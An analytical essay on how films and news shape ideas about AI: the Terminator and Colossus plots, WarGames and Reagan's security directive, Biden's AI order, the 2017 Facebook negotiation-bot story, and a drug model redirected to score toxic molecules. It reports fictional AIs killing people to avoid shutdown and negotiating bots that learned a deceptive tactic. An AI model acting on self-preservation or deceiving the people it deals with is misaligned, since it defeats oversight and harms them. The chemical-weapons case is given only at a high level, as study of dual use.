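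In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet's maker, Cyberdyne Systems, first supplies computers that fly American stealth bombers perfectly without crews. Congress then funds Skynet, which takes over strategic defence from people on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators try to shut it down, it launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russians will fire back at America. Three billion people die within a day. Skynet did not invent any of the weapons that kill them, and many of those weapons are Russian and outside its control.

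| Film | What people give the computer | What the computer works out or makes |
|---|---|---|
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Launch control of the missiles, with no way to take it back | New physics, before it takes power; a voice and plans for a larger computer, afterwards |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | The national defence network | A robot army and a time machine, after the nuclear war |
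| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Strategic defence | A shape-changing robot made of liquid metal, after the nuclear war |
| *Terminator 3* (2003) | The job of clearing a virus from military computers | The virus, which is Skynet itself, before the nuclear war |

Unlike in most such stories, the disaster in the first two *Terminator* films comes before the machine's remarkable invention. Skynet has already killed most of humanity and, by 2029, is losing to the survivors. As a last resort, it builds a time machine and sends a robot back to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born.

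The third film comes closer to the usual plot. Skynet spreads through the internet disguised as a virus, and the military tells it to remove the virus. By the time the heroes try to destroy Skynet's central computer, it runs on thousands of machines and has no centre to attack. Skynet takes power partly through its own trick, but it still needs the military's weapons to kill people.

In the second film, the fatal discovery has no original inventor. Cyberdyne's engineers get the crucial chip by studying the wreck of the robot that Skynet sent from the future in the first film, so they invent Skynet by copying its own work.

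### Fear of people, remembered as hatred

Reese says Skynet "saw all people as a threat", including those on its own side. In the second film, a robot that the resistance has reprogrammed says Skynet fought back after its operators panicked and tried to pull the plug, and like Reese, it doesn't mention hatred.

The BBC sees a contradiction between the two speeches. In the first, Skynet takes its job of finding threats too far, which resembles the careless programming that Bostrom worries about. In the second, it acts out of self-interest, a more human fault. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss AI risk, a writer called skluug reads both speeches as self-preservation. On this reading, the plot illustrates Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stop people from interfering with it, which researchers call *instrumental convergence*.

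The reading fits the speeches, but it assumes that Skynet protects itself for the sake of a goal, and the first two films never reveal what Skynet would do with the world once the people were gone. Colossus is a better illustration, because it seizes weapons and kills opponents to prevent war. So is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on the crew because it thinks shutting it down would endanger their mission.

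Many people still remember the machines as hating humanity. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who takes AI risk seriously, said in 2021 that the risk doesn't look much like a film in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". Tom Watts, who studies autonomous weapons, writes in Startup Daily's *How The Terminator is shaping our concerns about AI, 40 years on* that today's military robots don't "hate us as Skynet does". skluug suspects that some critics are thinking of *The Matrix* (1999), in which a machine gives an impassioned speech comparing humanity to a plague.

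The film's images are probably another, simpler reason viewers think Skynet hates humanity. The audience hears about a threat assessment for a few seconds, then watches a robot with red eyes and a metal skull pursue a frightened woman for most of the film. Reese's future also includes camps where machines dispose of human prisoners. Viewers can easily mistake this for hatred, because people who behave that way usually hate their victims. Later films encouraged the mistake. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet appears in human form and says that humanity's talk of peace is a lie, which sounds much more like contempt than self-defence.

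### How a metal skull became the picture of AI

*Colossus* had little chance of becoming the standard image of dangerous AI, because it flopped in cinemas and its villain is a set of cabinets inside a mountain. *The Terminator* cost $6.4 million to make and took $78.4 million. The BBC argues that its director, James Cameron, had the brilliant new idea of combining two older figures, the computer that runs out of control and the robot that kills. HAL and Colossus have no bodies. Skynet has none in the first film either, but it acts through the Terminator, and picture editors now routinely illustrate articles about AI with the robot's chrome skull.

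The Terminator's skull gives news outlets a picture for stories about AI, which is mostly software and otherwise leaves photographers only a person typing or a row of servers to shoot. Readers who see the robot also know instantly what kind of story to expect, even when the article turns out to be a different kind. The BBC reporter Sam Shead has complained that news outlets used stills from the Terminator films in stories about fairly small technical advances. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that people on all sides of the debate were annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator on every article about AI. He was presumably exaggerating, and both remarks are impressions from people who read a great deal of the coverage, not counts.

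By the time of the sixth film, *Terminator: Dark Fate*, comparisons between AI and Skynet were themselves news. The World Economic Forum's *Return of the killer robots* (2019) describes concern that the film could do for AI what *Jaws* did for sharks. In *Dark Fate*, the heroes have prevented Skynet from existing, but another AI built for cyberwarfare has taken its place. Reason's *The Terminator* (2024) describes AI and Skynet as long synonymous to people who know popular culture. In an episode of the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, a founder loses a focus group's support by assuring them that his software will not become another Skynet.

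Soldiers and officials also refer to *The Terminator*. In 2016 the American general Paul Selva called the legal and ethical problems of autonomous weapons the "Terminator conundrum". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* warns that when defence officials describe AI this way, they may hide its duller and more immediate uses, such as sorting data and supporting decisions. Curtin's *Apocalypse Delayed*, a textbook chapter on the second *Terminator* film, reports that after Israel released drone footage of the death of one of its chief enemies, a viewer compared it to a scene from *The Terminator*.

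The standard picture in articles about AI shows a Terminator, a robot that Skynet builds after the nuclear war. Editors don't illustrate the earlier decision to take people out of strategic defence, which lets Skynet start that war. The robot carries out its orders exactly, and the one in the second film protects a child just as reliably once people have changed its orders.

This matters for one of the main criticisms of the films. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, argues that their main danger is how well they might follow instructions, since cheap armed drones could kill large numbers of chosen people. That would be misuse, and a Terminator without Skynet illustrates it quite well. When the Terminator's skull appears above an article about AI going out of control, the

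picture therefore shows a weapon that follows instructions.

### Critics of the comparison

Some people reject the comparison with Skynet because they think it makes a remote danger look real. The AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, quoted by the BBC, writes that the Terminator story makes people worry about things they probably needn't, and distracts them from things that should concern them. Paul Scully, then Britain's technology minister, said in 2023 that people who talked only about a rogue Terminator would miss the good that AI can do.

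Others think the danger is real but that the film makes it look silly. Piper said stories of gun-carrying robots had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of them conclude that the whole idea is ridiculous. In his 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris called the film version a straw man, saying that nobody serious expected machines to become spontaneously malicious.

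Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher known for her work on bias, often appears among the critics. She made a fairly general point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists: "Pop culture has this huge power to shape peoples' thinking." The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, was more specific in a 2018 report on AI narratives. It found that popular stories tend to give AI a human-like body and swing between extreme hopes and extreme fears, and it worried that this would distort public debate about real AI systems.

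The complaint that AI is shown with a robot body applies more to news pictures than to these stories. Colossus has cameras and a voice but no body, and human agents carry out the killings it orders. Skynet attacks with missiles first and robots later. Someone who remembered either plot accurately would worry about computers that command weapons, a much more practical concern than metal skeletons.

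Objections to sudden awakenings are stronger against Skynet than against Colossus. Skynet becomes self-aware 25 days after activation, and the second film gives the time to the minute. The physicist David Deutsch's work suggests that self-awareness would not by itself give a machine a reason to kill anyone. He expects a general AI to be aware of itself only because it could be aware of all sorts of things. People who wait for a machine to wake up may also overlook systems that do damage without anything like an awakening. Colossus improves alarmingly fast but has no sudden awakening, and the trouble follows from the job and the weapons it had on its first day.

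### The case for saying yes

skluug's post is a reply to the critics who believe in the danger. It starts from an exchange in which the journalist Matt Yglesias played Piper a clip of *Terminator 2* and asked whether the threat was "for real". Piper said that AI risk didn't look much like *Terminator*. skluug would have said yes, apart from the time travel. The argument has two premises: people may eventually build AI that is more powerful than they are, and that AI may not share their goals. These premises make rogue AI a plausible film plot, and they are also why some researchers fear it.

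Advocates who deny the likeness because it sounds crazy are also choosing words for their effect on the audience, when they should first consider whether their words are true. The denial may not even work, because listeners who are told that the danger is nothing like *Terminator*, and then hear about machines wiping out humanity, may suspect that they have misunderstood or that the speaker is hiding something. On this view, it would be better to admit cheerfully that the idea sounds mad and then defend it.

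skluug also thinks that films can help. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how a comet struck Jupiter in the 1990s, and how the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed at about the time that efforts to track dangerous asteroids won lasting support from both American parties. But a real collision had just been in the news, so the films can't take all the credit, and Ord himself doubted that other risks could repeat this success.

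In the post, skluug concedes that *Terminator* barely shows superintelligence, since people fight the machines on fairly even terms, and complains that the machines never do anything particularly clever, such as inventing nanotechnology. A time machine is surely a cleverer invention than nanotechnology, but Skynet uses it rather unimaginatively, to send one assassin at a time. In skluug's view, the film's lack of superintelligence would make the real danger "worse than Terminator", rather than unlike it.

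In a Vox article, the journalist Dylan Matthews argued that an AI catastrophe would be creepier than *The Terminator*, drawing on two scenarios by the researcher Paul Christiano. In one, machines seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano then explained that he had meant power in general, with control of the military as a central example, which brings his scenario considerably closer to Skynet. A post by skluug also pointed out that Matthews had wrongly described Skynet as built on purpose to slaughter humans. A reply under the post, apparently from Matthews, admits that he hadn't seen the film in a while.

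Skluug is mostly right about the outcome. Many worried researchers fear machines that work against human interests and that people can't stop, and both films show such machines. An advocate who believes in that danger gives Yglesias a misleading answer by flatly saying no.

But in both films, governments give Skynet and Colossus their power at the start, so the premises leave out how a machine might gain it on its own. The governments' decisions supply opportunity, one of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control. In the scenarios that worry researchers most, gaining power is the difficult part, and a machine may have to do it while people are trying to stop it. Much of the dispute between experts is about whether any system could do this, and neither film helps much to settle it.

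A literal comparison with the films could therefore reassure people. If the lesson of Skynet is to keep computers from controlling nuclear weapons, governments seem to have learned it. Startup Daily reports that American officials have said AI will never make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Someone who knew only the films might conclude that the problem was solved, and see no reason to worry about a system that has no weapons but can write software, earn money or persuade people to work for it.

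In claiming that denying the likeness confuses people, skluug offers reasoning but no data about audiences. Critics who say the films mislead people mostly do the same. Curtin, for instance, argues that *Terminator 2* makes it harder for experts to give a sober account of AI, but relies on experts' complaints about films and a general opinion poll. A survey experiment on "killer robots" and interviews with people who cite *Terminator* come closer to testing what audiences take from such stories.

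Until there is better evidence, an advocate could reasonably answer Yglesias, "Yes, the worry is that AI could escape our control and kill us. But it might not need anyone to give it the missiles." The advocate would then be admitting the likeness, as skluug wants people to do, while correcting the part of the plot that is most likely to mislead.

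## Two films that reached American presidents

Writers credit two films about dangerous machines with changing American policy. *WarGames* probably sped up a policy that some officials already wanted, but the evidence that *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* had any effect is very weak. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983 and signed a directive on computer security fifteen months later. Joe Biden watched the *Mission: Impossible* film in 2023 and signed an executive order on AI that October.

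### Reagan's question

In *WarGames*, Matthew Broderick plays a teenager who has his computer dial every telephone number in a Californian town, looking for unreleased games. He gets into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. The military has recently put this computer in charge of launching nuclear missiles, because too many officers refused to launch them in a drill. The boy starts a game of Global Thermonuclear War, and the computer begins working out the real launch codes. It stops only after playing noughts and crosses against itself and learning that some games have no winner. As in *Colossus*, people give the machine its weapons, but here the machine's discovery prevents a nuclear war.

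The usual account of what happened next comes from *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016) by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who drew on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday he met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his index cards, described the plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". A series of memos and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145).

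Other accounts differ on the details. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991), by the Reagan biographer Lou Cannon, puts the meeting two days after the screening and has Reagan exclaim that the boy "had tied into NORAD!" Cannon doesn't mention a question to Vessey. He would have had every reason to include it if he had known about it, because his article argues that Reagan got his picture of the world from films. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, the press aide Mark Weinberg, who was at the screening, remembers Nancy Reagan asking whether it could really happen. The President's doctor said yes, he had done it himself, then explained that he meant the scene in which Broderick uses a ring pull to get a free call from a payphone.

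All three accounts agree that Reagan saw the film and described it to members of Congress soon afterwards. The exchange with Vessey matters most for the claim about policy, and the evidence for it comes mainly from Kaplan's research more than thirty years later.

### What officials already knew

Vessey could answer within a week because his staff took the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *Dark Territory*, Kaplan's history of cyber war, explains that Latham had worked at the NSA and knew how deeply it had got into Soviet communications. Some NSA analysts had already realised that the Soviet Union could do the same to America, and the agency had set up a Computer Security Center towards the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency.

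The warning went back even further, to 1967, when the computer engineer Willis Ware pointed out that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could get into one part of a network and roam through the rest. Shortly afterwards, the Pentagon launched the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The ARPANET's chief scientist had begged his superior not to burden the project with security, saying it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles.

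The film's screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, doubted that anyone could reach a NORAD computer by telephone, so they asked Ware. He had helped design NORAD's software, and he told them some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. Lasker, whose parents used to have the Reagans to dinner, later arranged the Camp David screening through Nancy Reagan.

The film therefore brought an expert's neglected warning to the one person whose questions officials had to answer. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work as film advisers, told MEL Magazine that he calls it "The WarGames Effect" when scientists help to put a frightening future on the screen in the hope that people will act to prevent it. Latham and Ware were old friends, so the Pentagon's answer was not an entirely independent check on the film.

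### How the directive came about

Declassified papers show some of what happened in the fifteen months between the question and the signature. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) includes a cover note dated 7 September about a small working group that was rewriting PD-24, Carter's 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. A National Security Council staff member had convened the group, which first met on 29 August and worked from an NSA draft. The new draft covered computers as well as telecommunications. The note describes the NSA's expanded role as controversial and doesn't mention Reagan's question or the film.

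The controversy was about power over other agencies' computers. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* warns that the draft would cover every automated system, even word processors. It would also make the whole government use the NSA's standards and take away other agencies' right to buy their own computers. According to CIA (1983) correspondence that runs into February 1984, the agency's deputy director got computer security removed from the draft. The NSA then wrote another draft, which reportedly contained "all the things we were against in the earlier version".

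These papers don't settle whether the film is the reason the directive covered computers. Computers entered the draft within three months of Reagan's question, as one would expect if the film had prompted the change. But the CIA was then able to remove them, which would be odd if everyone understood that the President had personally asked for computer security. The NSA, which put them back, stood to gain much authority from the directive whether or not Reagan had seen the film.

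Congress was also interested. In October 1983, *Telecommunications Security and Privacy*, testimony from GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, called for a comprehensive policy. A House subcommittee made its own recommendations in April 1984, and GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) found the directive broadly consistent with them. There were real break-ins too. In the summer of 1983, the FBI caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at several institutions, including the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

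Some directive on computer security would therefore probably have appeared in the mid-1980s without *WarGames*, though perhaps later and with less attention from the White House. The film had also reached Congress, which makes it hard to be more precise. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees considering the first federal laws against hacking watched clips from it. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Bankston's example may be better evidence of the film's influence than NSDD-145, because lawmakers openly discussed the film while working on the bills.

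### Which danger the directive addressed

*WarGames* shows the danger of an outsider getting into a military computer and the danger of trusting that computer with nuclear weapons. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), deals only with the first. It describes government systems as "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access" and other technical attacks, and lists foreign powers, terrorists and criminals as possible attackers. It sets up a steering group and a committee, and puts the NSA director in charge of standards. The released text, which omits one passage, has nothing about nuclear launches or machines that act by themselves.

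The second danger, removing people from decisions about nuclear weapons, was the one Lasker had meant as the film's message. He recalls that the general in charge of NORAD loved the idea of keeping people involved and complained that the Pentagon kept pressing him to take them out. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for Broderick's character, says that after Reagan saw the film, both superpowers took more of their systems offline and brought more people back into the decision process. Lewis gives no evidence for this, and there is none in the directive.

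The directive had some effect, but it did not last long in its original form. In October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to giving a spy agency power over civilian computers, and Congress passed his bill to take that power away. President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive in 1990. According to Kaplan, when computer break-ins alarmed the White House again in the later 1990s, senior officials had forgotten NSDD-145 or never heard of it.

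Most of the people who tell this story have some reason to like it. Kaplan's article appeared shortly before his book, which opens with the same scene. Lasker co-wrote the film, and Bankston calls it his favourite. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* presents the story as one of the best examples of science fiction "directly influencing policy". But Kaplan also provides much of the evidence against a simple version of the story, including Ware's early warning and the years of work inside the NSA.

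Weinberg, who wrote a book about Reagan's film nights, firmly denies that films shaped Reagan's policies on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons. He says Reagan watched films for entertainment. This doesn't contradict Kaplan, whose claim is about computer security, a subject on which Reagan probably had few settled opinions.

### Biden and the Entity

The villain of *Dead Reckoning* is the Entity, an AI that began as an American cyberweapon and escaped its makers' control. It sinks a submarine in the opening minutes, fakes voices and images, and gets into the networks of the world's intelligence agencies. Governments compete to capture it because each wants to use it. The Entity's power comes from controlling information, so it has little need to invent a weapon.

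The claim about Biden comes from one remark by Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him at Camp David. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported the remark for the Associated Press in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* on 30 October, the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about what could go wrong with AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

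Reed's wording implies that Biden was worried before he saw the film. Within days, other outlets had turned the remark into a causal claim. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, and TheBlaze ran the headline *Villain in action movie helped prompt Joe Biden's latest executive order*. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, went further and reversed Reed's account by placing Biden's concern after the film. The columnist Taylor Millard joked that this might be the only executive order "ever inspired by Tom Cruise".

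The dates also weaken the case for the film's influence. It opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. On 21 July, Biden announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, and the White House said it was already developing an executive order. Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of leading AI companies in May. Reed gave no date for the screening, but unless the White House got an early copy, Biden could have seen the film at most nine days before the July announcement.

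Biden had also seen more direct evidence of what AI could do. Millard quotes Reed as saying that Biden was "impressed and alarmed" after seeing fake AI images of himself and his dog and learning how little recorded speech a computer needs to clone a voice. The Entity plays similar tricks, so the film may have made an existing worry more vivid. Nobody has reported that Biden asked his staff a question because of the film, as Reagan reportedly did, or that they changed a line of the order because of it.

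Reed led the order's creation, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile based on interviews with him, so he knew its history better than almost anyone. He also had an interest in getting people to read about it, and an anecdote about Tom Cruise attracts readers who would skip an article on safety standards. He claimed only that Biden saw the film and found it worrying, and he seems a reliable witness to that.

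The order covered far more than the danger shown in the film. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) lists privacy, civil rights, consumers, workers and competition among the order's subjects, alongside safety and security. The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Its definition of those models included ones that might evade human control through deception, which fits the Entity, as well as ones that might help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. But the order left military and intelligence uses of AI largely to a separate memorandum, so a government cyberweapon like the Entity would have fallen mostly outside it.

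Biden would almost certainly have signed much the same order if he had not watched the film that weekend. The order lasted less than fifteen months. Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing it, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, which aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

### Films as a way of talking

An opinion article in The Washington Times (2018) urged Trump to watch *WarGames* too, before he met the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. The article also made the unverifiable suggestion that the film was "perhaps" in the back of Reagan's mind at his 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev.

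More often, politicians use a film to describe a position they hold for other reasons. In June 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, opposed a plan to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, and said she would not vote for the development of Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*. Her main complaint was that the plan took power away from the states, and she could have made it without having seen the film. The Senate removed the plan from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, but her remark does little to show that the film saved state AI laws.

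## News reports of a secret language and 40,000 poisons

In the summer of 2017, news outlets around the world reported that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented its own language. In March 2022, they reported that another AI had invented 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Both stories were based on real research, and in both the press described a machine finding something dangerous by itself. Almost every frightening detail in the Facebook story was wrong. The chemical weapons story contained a fair warning, but many headlines credited the machine with something people had told it to do.

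### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Facebook's researchers wanted to build a program that could haggle. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole set. A ball might be worth three points to one player and nothing to the other. If the players cannot agree, both score zero.

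The researchers collected 5,808 of these negotiations between people and trained a program to imitate them. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had it practise against another program and rewarded it for the points it won. This is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. After each negotiation, every word that the program had produced received credit of roughly

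γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the program's score, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the dialogue and t is the word's position in it. The researchers set γ at 0.95, so words near the end got more credit. The program became more likely to reuse its words after a better deal than usual and less likely to reuse them after a worse one.

This formula doesn't measure whether the words are English. That hardly matters if the partner is a fixed program that imitates people, because it responds sensibly only to something like English. But when the researchers let both programs learn at once, each could adapt to the other's odd wording, and the two drifted away from human language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared the result to shorthand. He suggested that if someone says "the" five times, a partner might take it as a request for five copies of an item.

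In the sample that newspapers quoted most, a program named Bob offered "i can i i everything else". Another named Alice answered "balls have zero to me to me to me", and went on repeating "to me". The exchange appeared in the magazine Fast Co. Design a month after the paper, which doesn't include it. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) has a longer version. Some negotiations in this style ended in a deal, even though the exchange looks eerie.

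Lewis and colleagues discuss the drift in only a couple of sentences. They kept the partner program fixed, and after every four rounds of reward-based training they gave the learning program one round of ordinary training on human dialogues. They wanted programs that could bargain with people, who would have no use for a private code. The paper described this fix by mid-June, at least six weeks before the newspapers reported an emergency.

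The drift was a small, harmless case of misalignment. The researchers wanted programs that would bargain in English, but in those early experiments they rewarded the programs only for bargaining.

The paper also reported that the programs sometimes showed interest in an item that was worthless to them, then gave it up later as though making a sacrifice. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their programs had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". This may overstate what some fairly simple software did, since a program can find that asking for a worthless item early leads to better deals without having any notion of what its partner believes. Still, picking up a dishonest tactic simply because it leads to better deals is much closer to what worries AI researchers than the gibberish is. The Independent mentions the tactic near the end of its article, but most of the headlines were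 about the language.

The programs weren't especially good at negotiating, either. The best one averaged 4.6 points to people's 4.2, but more than 40% of its negotiations with people ended without a deal, largely because it compromised so little that they preferred to leave with nothing.

### How a changed setting became an emergency

The most alarming phrase in the coverage came from Facebook itself, which wrote in *Deal or no deal?*, a blog post of 14 June 2017, that when both agents learned at once, they "developed their own language for negotiating". Later that month, the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) repeated the claim fairly calmly, presenting it as a glimpse of the future of language.

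*How the story of Facebook shutting its AI*, by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, reconstructs what happened next. On 14 July, Fast Co. Design published the exchange between Bob and Alice and asked in its headline whether people should stop AI from inventing languages. The next day, Elon Musk told American state governors that AI was an existential risk, and by 25 July he and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, were quarrelling about it in public. The shutdown headlines appeared between 30 July and 1 August. Most Indian outlets took the story from a news agency, which had taken it from Tech Times. Tech Times had taken it from Inquisitr, which had reused the exchange from Fast Co. Design. The agency also wrongly dated the experiment to just after the quarrel, so events seemed to have quickly proved Zuckerberg wrong.

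As the story spread, news reports presented the researchers' change to their experiment as an act of fear. Wehner (2017), in *Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI*, wrote that Facebook "had no choice but to shut down the system". Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* gave the reason as "things got out of hand". The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel announced an "artificial intelligence emergency". Some reports also depicted the programs as robots. TheBlaze's headline was *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they begin speaking their own language* (2017), and the Sun added pictures of scary-looking androids, according to the BBC's *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media*.

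Several reporters mentioned Skynet, but their story is much closer to *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which two computers switch to a language that no human can read and frightened leaders cut the link. The newspapers' version ends more happily because the engineers shut the system down in time. Without the engineers' panic, the newspapers would be reporting only that some researchers had adjusted their training method.

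Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He added that if changing an experiment counted as shutting down AI, then every AI researcher was shutting down AI whenever they stopped a job on a computer. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Fast Co. Design article, agreed that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots, but told BOOM that this had probably involved shutting them down briefly. The reports of panic therefore had no basis, although "shut down" was defensible if taken literally.

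Companies that publicise AI research bear some of the blame. In The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complains that corporate laboratories promote their results in a way that most natural scientists would once have found unbecoming. Facebook's post had claimed that its bots could "think intelligently about what to say", which invites readers to imagine that the bots have other thoughts too. In *If software is narrative* (2018), a study of the stories people tell about computer programs, Natale blames an unclear press release, technical misunderstanding and the media's eagerness for a sensation. Natale also argues that people make sense of software with stories they already know, because hardly anyone can see how it works. The chatbots' few lines of gibberish were easy to fit into such a story because readers could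 not see the programs that produced them.

### Quick corrections with little reach

Corrections came quickly. On 31 July, Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a Facebook post. The same day, McKay's Gizmodo article, *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (2017), accurately explained why the researchers had stepped in. The Register and the BBC also debunked the story on 1 August. On 2 August, The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) reported on the BBC's debunking.

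McKay, one of the debunkers, mistakenly describes the research as an effort to build a "generative adversarial network", a phrase that Fast Co. Design had also used. That is a different technique, in which one program produces fakes and another tries to spot them.

The Independent only partly corrected its article. When Kirkpatrick (2017) quoted it on 31 July in *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking*, the article began by saying Facebook had "shut down two artificial intelligences". It now begins by saying Facebook abandoned an experiment, and a note at the end explains that the programs weren't doing the work required. But the headline still says that robots were shut down, and many people who come across the article will read only the headline. Fox News's copy of Wehner's article, dated 26 September, has no correction.

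Nobody seems to have measured how many readers of the scare also saw a correction, and the available figures are weak. *Please construct a list of the top 20 most popular articles*, which the research service Wonder compiled from free tools with rounded counts, ranks a version from The Epoch Times first among the year's articles on AI, with about 400,000 shares, twice as many as the runner-up. Poynter's *The Week in Fact-Checking* (2018) cites a BuzzFeed News analysis of the 50 most viral fake stories of 2017, in which the matching fact checks drew only 0.5% as much engagement on Facebook. That analysis covers hoaxes on every subject, so it gives only a rough idea of how a correction to this story would compare. Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) was still correcting posts about the bots, again illustrated with frightening robots, though by then each post was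 getting only hundreds of interactions.

Some of the worry was sensible. McKay allowed that there are probably good reasons not to let intelligent machines use a language people can't follow, and that such a system might be very hard to debug. Lewis was more dismissive, telling Snopes that AI systems "are always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people". This is less reassuring than he intended, because the programs' language had drifted while they were pursuing the goal people had given them. The press could have used the episode to explain this real problem, but presented it as a rebellion instead.

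### A drug model with its score reversed

The headlines about the 2022 story were closer to the research behind them. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, looks for medicines with a *generative model*, software that proposes new molecules. The software also predicts each molecule's toxicity and gives toxic ones lower scores.

The company was invited to a conference hosted by Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, which works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, to speak about how such software could be misused. This led to a short article in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), who admit that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us". In *It's about ethics in drug discovery* (2022), a thread on the forum MetaFilter,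 one reader responded by prescribing them "remedial science fiction reading". The reader has a point, because someone who had grown up on stories of clever machines and deadly inventions would at least have asked whether the software could be misused.

According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and its senior scientist Fabio Urbina came up with the experiment. They reversed the scoring so that the software rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it, and left the software running overnight. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

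These were predictions, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computer methods for finding cancer drugs, notes that the study showed how easily people can redirect such software and how much it will then produce, but did not show that any particular new molecule is toxic. The best sign that the search was finding dangerous molecules is that the list included known weapons. *AI designs chemical weapons*, a newsletter article, points out that some of these weren't in the researchers' starting data, so the software had found real poisons that it hadn't been given. This makes the rest of the list more worrying than random guesses would be, but a prediction about an unfamiliar molecule can easily be wrong.

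The number 40,000 mostly reflects the speed of the computer, and one molecule that somebody could make and use would matter more than the whole list. A study quoted by Lawfare puts the number of possible molecules above 10^60, which is why chemists want computers to help them search. The software could presumably have produced a longer list if the company had left it running for another night.

The study is an unusually clear case of dual use, because the same toxicity predictions that protect patients also make poisons easier to find. The company couldn't remove the harmful use and keep the beneficial one. Some other dangers are easier to separate from the benefits. For example, a chatbot can refuse to answer a particular question and remain useful for everything else.

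*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper on how to review such research, describes the same difficulty in biology: a model for designing antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Such models increasingly predict results that scientists once had to find by trial and error in the laboratory, which saves work for anyone who uses them.

### Who invented the poisons?

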